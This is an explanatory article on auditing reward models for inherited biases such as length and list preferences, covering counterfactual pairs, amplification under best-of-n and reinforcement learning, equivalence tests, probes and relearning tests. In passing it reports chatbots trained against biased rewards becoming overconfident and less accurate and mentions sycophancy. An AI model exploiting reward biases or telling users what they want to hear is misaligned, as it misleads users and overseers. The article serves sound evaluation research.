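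Counterfactual pairs avoid this by changing one feature of a response and keeping the rest the same. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built such a test from school mathematics problems. For each problem they had a correct answer (171 words on average), a wrong answer of similar length (184 words) and a padded version of the correct answer (477 words). A preference model that ignores length should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded.

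None of the five reward models tested was equally accurate regardless of which answer was longer. An older one chose correctly more often when the correct answer was padded. Several newer ones did the opposite and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one, probably because their developers had trained them on data chosen to discourage verbosity. These newer models would have passed a test that checks only for a preference for long answers.

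The rewriting can introduce other differences. Researchers usually have a language model add the feature, which may leave traces of that model's style. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' scores depend slightly on how typical a response is of particular language models, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction for some of them. If only one response in each pair has been rewritten, a preference for the rewriting model's style could look like a preference for jokes or lists. Having the same model rewrite both versions reduces the problem, and people should check a sample for changes in meaning.

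The pairs should cover topics in the curated data, topics that appeared only in the forum data, and topics in neither. A bias that fine-tuning has offset but not removed may be absent on the curated topics and still present on the forum-only ones. For a model trained on Stack Exchange votes and fine-tuned on everyday chat, the forum-only topics might include legal procedure or statistics.

For each group, the inherited bias is the rate at which forum-trained models choose the response with the feature, minus the baselines' rate. The target is a difference of zero, even if neither rate is 50%. If both sets of models have a rate of 70%, for example, only human judges can determine whether that is too high. On the counterfactual pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built, preference models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

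Rates are also easier to compare than raw scores. Fine-tuning may leave one model with scores twice as spread out as another's, which doubles every gap without changing which responses the model prefers. Researchers who compare gaps should first divide them by the spread of each model's scores on ordinary responses.

Before trusting a result of zero bias, researchers should check that their test can find a small bias when there is one. To check their method of comparing language models, Christian and colleagues trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words connected with authority, then looked at which of several measures recovered those words. Researchers studying forum bias could plant a weak preference for anecdotes in a baseline model and see whether the test pairs reveal it.

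### Selection and reinforcement learning

A bias that looks negligible when a preference model compares two responses can matter when a system uses the model to choose among many. Suppose that half of a chatbot's responses contain a list, that lists have no effect on quality, and that the preference model's scores follow a bell curve. The table shows how often the chosen response contains a list when the system picks the highest-scoring of 64 responses.

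| Share of pairs in which the model prefers the list | Share of chosen responses with a list |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 52% | about 54% |
| 55% | about 60% |

The highest of 64 scores lies far in the tail, where a small advantage matters more than in a typical pair.

Reinforcement learning can magnify a bias much further. In the usual form, training rewards the chatbot for high scores and penalises it for moving away from its starting behaviour. The best possible result of this training gives a response $y$ the probability

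$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the response's original probability, $r$ is its score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If a preference of 0.1 points for a feature remained, a response with the feature would have only a 52.5% chance of being preferred to an equally good response without it. But with $\beta = 0.02$, the value Lamparth and colleagues used in their experiment, the same preference would multiply the odds of producing the first response rather than the second by $e^5$, or about 148. Real training stops well before this limit, so the actual effect is smaller and depends on how long and how hard the developer trains.

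The comparison should therefore include chatbots. The researchers would use the forum-trained and baseline preference models to select responses, or to train copies of the same chatbot, and then count the jokes, lists and words in the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two chatbots from different model families, since the outcome depends on what the chatbot tends to write. *BiasReducer* (2026), which proposes a way to edit biased reward models, tested one of its edited models with both selection and reinforcement learning.

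Researchers also need to measure features that nobody tried to change. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a length penalty from each score. As the penalty rose, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale of 0 to 1, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty caused none of these shifts. The team ran every setting with four seeds.

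Curated data that discourage long answers might have a similar side effect, although this experiment changed the score directly rather than fine-tuning the reward model. A forum-trained model could lose its length bias but become more tolerant of overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

Results combined across many prompts can also hide a bias that affects which response is selected. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models. Across all prompts together, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a system that picks the best of several responses compares responses to the same prompt. Within individual AlpacaEval prompts, the four newest models tended to score shorter responses higher after the correction,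 and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose a forum-trained model chooses the longer answer in 51% of 500 pairs, and its baseline does so in 50% of 500. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to +7 percentage points. If the true difference were 4 points, a test of this size would miss it about three times in four. A small study could miss almost any bias, so a nonsignificant difference does not show that the bias has been removed.

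An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, and then have to show that the true difference lies inside it. In practice, they conclude that two models are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval falls within the margin, which gives a 5% chance of wrongly declaring equivalence when the difference is exactly at the margin. The number of pairs needed for each model is

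$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha} + z_{1-\beta/2})^2 \; 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the chance of failing to show equivalence when the models really are the same, and has nothing to do with the penalty in reinforcement learning. The margin is $\delta$, the error rate is $\alpha$ and the rate of choosing the longer answer is $p$. With a margin of 2 points, rates near 50%, an error rate of 5% and an 80% chance of success, the two $z$ values are 1.645 and 1.282, and

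$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 1.282)^2 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 10{,}700$$

With that many pairs, the observed difference has to be smaller than about 0.9 points. A margin of 5 points would need only about 1,700 pairs per model, and a margin of 1 point about 42,800. These numbers apply to each group of topics separately. Ten rewrites of the same answer don't count as ten independent pairs.

Testing both models on the same pairs reduces the number of pairs needed, because hard or unusual pairs then affect both models. The share of pairs on which the models choose differently then replaces $2p(1-p)$. If that share is 10%, about 2,140 pairs are enough for a 2-point margin.

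More test pairs cannot make up for too few training runs. If the standard deviation of a model's rate across seeds is 1 point, researchers need about 6 runs in each group to show equivalence within 2 points, even with unlimited test pairs. If it is 2 points, they need about 18 runs in each group. Nobody has published this standard deviation for forum-trained models, so a study would have to estimate it from its first few runs.

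The margin should depend on how the difference affects users. In the list example, a 5-point difference between pairs became a 10-point difference in the chosen responses, which many developers would want to know about. A 2-point difference became about 4 points.

Fein and colleagues used a related method to test whether removing biases had made their reward models much less accurate. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction, and a statistical test ruled out a loss of more than 5 points. They chose that margin because it was about the gap between the five best models on the public leaderboard. The margin was sensible for a claim about accuracy, but it would be too loose for showing that a bias has gone. Their test was also one-sided, whereas a test for inherited bias has to rule out differences in both directions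 because fine-tuning can overcorrect.

### Looking for the bias inside the network

A model can pass every behavioural test and still contain something that would bring the bias back. Researchers can look for it with a probe, which searches the network's internal numbers for a direction that corresponds to the feature.

Fein and colleagues took the numbers that enter the last layer, averaged them over long answers and over short ones, and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling, this gives a direction $p$ of length 1. They then removed it from the numbers $h$ for each response:

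$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

The last layer is a weighted sum, so researchers can calculate exactly how much of the gap between two scores comes from that direction. In an older reward model with a strong preference for long responses, removing the direction reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.61 to 0.07 on responses unlike those used to find the direction.

Testing whether a bias was inherited would require running the same procedure on the forum-trained models and their baselines. Evidence of inheritance would be a length direction that contributes more to the scores in the forum-trained models than in the baselines. Finding a length direction would not be enough, because nearly any language model will have one, and networks represent many things that don't affect the score.

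Even then, the direction may contain useful information. Fein and colleagues tried to remove reward models' bias towards confident wording. In one model, this raised the correlation between the confidence the model rewarded and the correctness of the answer from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, apparently because the direction also contained information about which answers deserved confidence. A larger contribution from that direction in a forum-trained model could therefore reflect better judgement.

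Probes can also miss a bias. Fein and colleagues tried to stop reward models from agreeing with users' wrong answers, but could not find a direction whose removal did this without also making the models agree less with right answers. Some models, particularly small ones, may spread a single bias over several directions. A probe built from everyday chat might also miss a bias that only affects legal questions. A probe's failure to find a bias is therefore weak evidence that the bias has been removed.

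### Testing whether the bias returns faster

Researchers have faced a similar problem in machine unlearning, which is meant to make a trained model forget particular material. They usually check whether it worked by retraining the model briefly and measuring how quickly it relearns the material.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, used several methods to make a 6-billion-parameter language model forget a set of texts. One method cut its accuracy on those texts from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One more pass over the texts restored it to about 77%. The researchers conclude that the method had suppressed the information rather than erasing it. They add that small changes near a model's output can ruin its accuracy while leaving its underlying features intact.

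But their main experiments don't include a control model that never saw the texts, so some of the recovery could be new learning. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) show how much such a control matters in *Source-Free Class Relearning*. They took image classifiers that had supposedly forgotten one kind of object and adjusted only the output layer, using random artificial inputs instead of real pictures. They did the same to classifiers trained from the start without that kind of object.

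On CIFAR-10, these control classifiers came to recognise up to 54% of pictures of an object they had never been trained on, because features learned from other objects were enough. After unlearning with SCRUB, the figure was at most 47%, which would look like a failure to forget without the control. After unlearning with Bad Teacher, it was between 77% and nearly 100%, and only the excess over the control suggests that some of the original training remained.

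Preference models would need the same control, and perhaps need it more. *From Lists to Emojis* used only about 100 pairs to create a clear preference for lists, so a baseline could also acquire one in a few updates. Researchers would therefore train forum-trained and baseline models on a small number of pairs that reward the suspect feature, and compare how often each model prefers that feature after every few updates. If a forum-trained model acquires the preference sooner, it may have kept part of its old one.

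In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found evidence that such a difference can exist between models with matching behaviour. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it significantly faster. A new network trained only to copy the English-only model's outputs learned Korean at about the same speed as that model, so the advantage must have been in the old weights.

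A behavioural test of a preference model would check whether its outputs match a baseline's. But a forum-trained model could agree with its baseline on every test pair and still regain a preference for jokes more quickly than the baseline would learn one. This could matter to developers who fine-tune such a model again on their own data.

The relearning test can still give a false positive. In Anthropic's 2021 experiments, a forum stage helped a model learn many tasks from fewer pairs, so a forum-trained model may learn everything faster. To check, the researchers could teach both models a preference unrelated to the forum, such as favouring answers that mention a colour. If the forum-trained model learns faster only when the preference is for jokes, the most likely explanation is that some of the old bias remains.

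Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe another source of false alarms in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. A model can learn more from the retraining data than researchers intended. They fine-tuned a language model on some questions from a set about fictitious authors, which was created after the model's release, so the model could not already have known the answers. Its accuracy then rose on questions it had not seen, evidently because the questions shared patterns that made the right answers easier to guess. Pairs meant to revive a preference for anecdotes might similarly teach a model to favour informal writing in general.

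The test can also miss a bias that remains. Feng and colleagues found that models usually recovered lost material from fewer examples when the retraining data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. Results also depended on the answer format. With an optimised prompt, a model chose the right letter in 53.9% of multiple-choice questions about material it had supposedly forgotten, but it gave the right answer in its own words only 26.3% of the time. Researchers testing preference models should therefore try retraining on both forum posts and chatbot responses, and measure the bias both in pairwise comparisons and in the responses the model selects. Lee and colleagues also tried several learning rates and reported the fastest recovery, because a badly chosen rate can make any model look as if it has forgotten.

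Even a careful audit can fail for reasons unrelated to forgetting. Dehghani and colleagues tested a method called DELETE on models that had forgotten several kinds of object. Their audit recovered nothing after five kinds were removed but recovered some after ten were removed. They attribute the difference to how the audit assigns its artificial inputs rather than to more thorough forgetting in the first model.

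### What each result would mean

The table applies only if the forum-trained model had the bias before fine-tuning. "Equivalent" means the confidence interval for the difference lies within the chosen margin.

| Result after curated fine-tuning | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| The bias is near zero, but there is no baseline | Fine-tuning changed the model's choices on the tested prompts. It may have erased the bias or only offset it. |
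| Forum-trained and baseline models differ on familiar topics | Part of the forum bias survived, or fine-tuning overcorrected it, depending on the direction. |
| They are equivalent on familiar topics but differ on unfamiliar ones | Fine-tuning hid the bias where the curated data reached and left it elsewhere. |
| The difference is not significant, but the interval extends beyond the margin | None. The study needs more pairs or more training runs. |
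| Both have the bias and are equivalent on all topics | The forum stage adds no more than the margin. The bias comes from the base model or the curated data. |
| They are equivalent on all pairs, but the chatbots they train differ | The forum stage still affects users, through a difference too small for the pairs to detect or through another feature. |
| They and their chatbots are equivalent, but the forum-trained model regains this bias faster and learns unrelated preferences at the same speed | The bias no longer affects behaviour, but a remnant probably remains in the weights and further training could revive it. |
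| They and their chatbots are equivalent, and both acquire the bias at the same speed | The best available evidence of removal, for the tested bias, topics and chatbots. |
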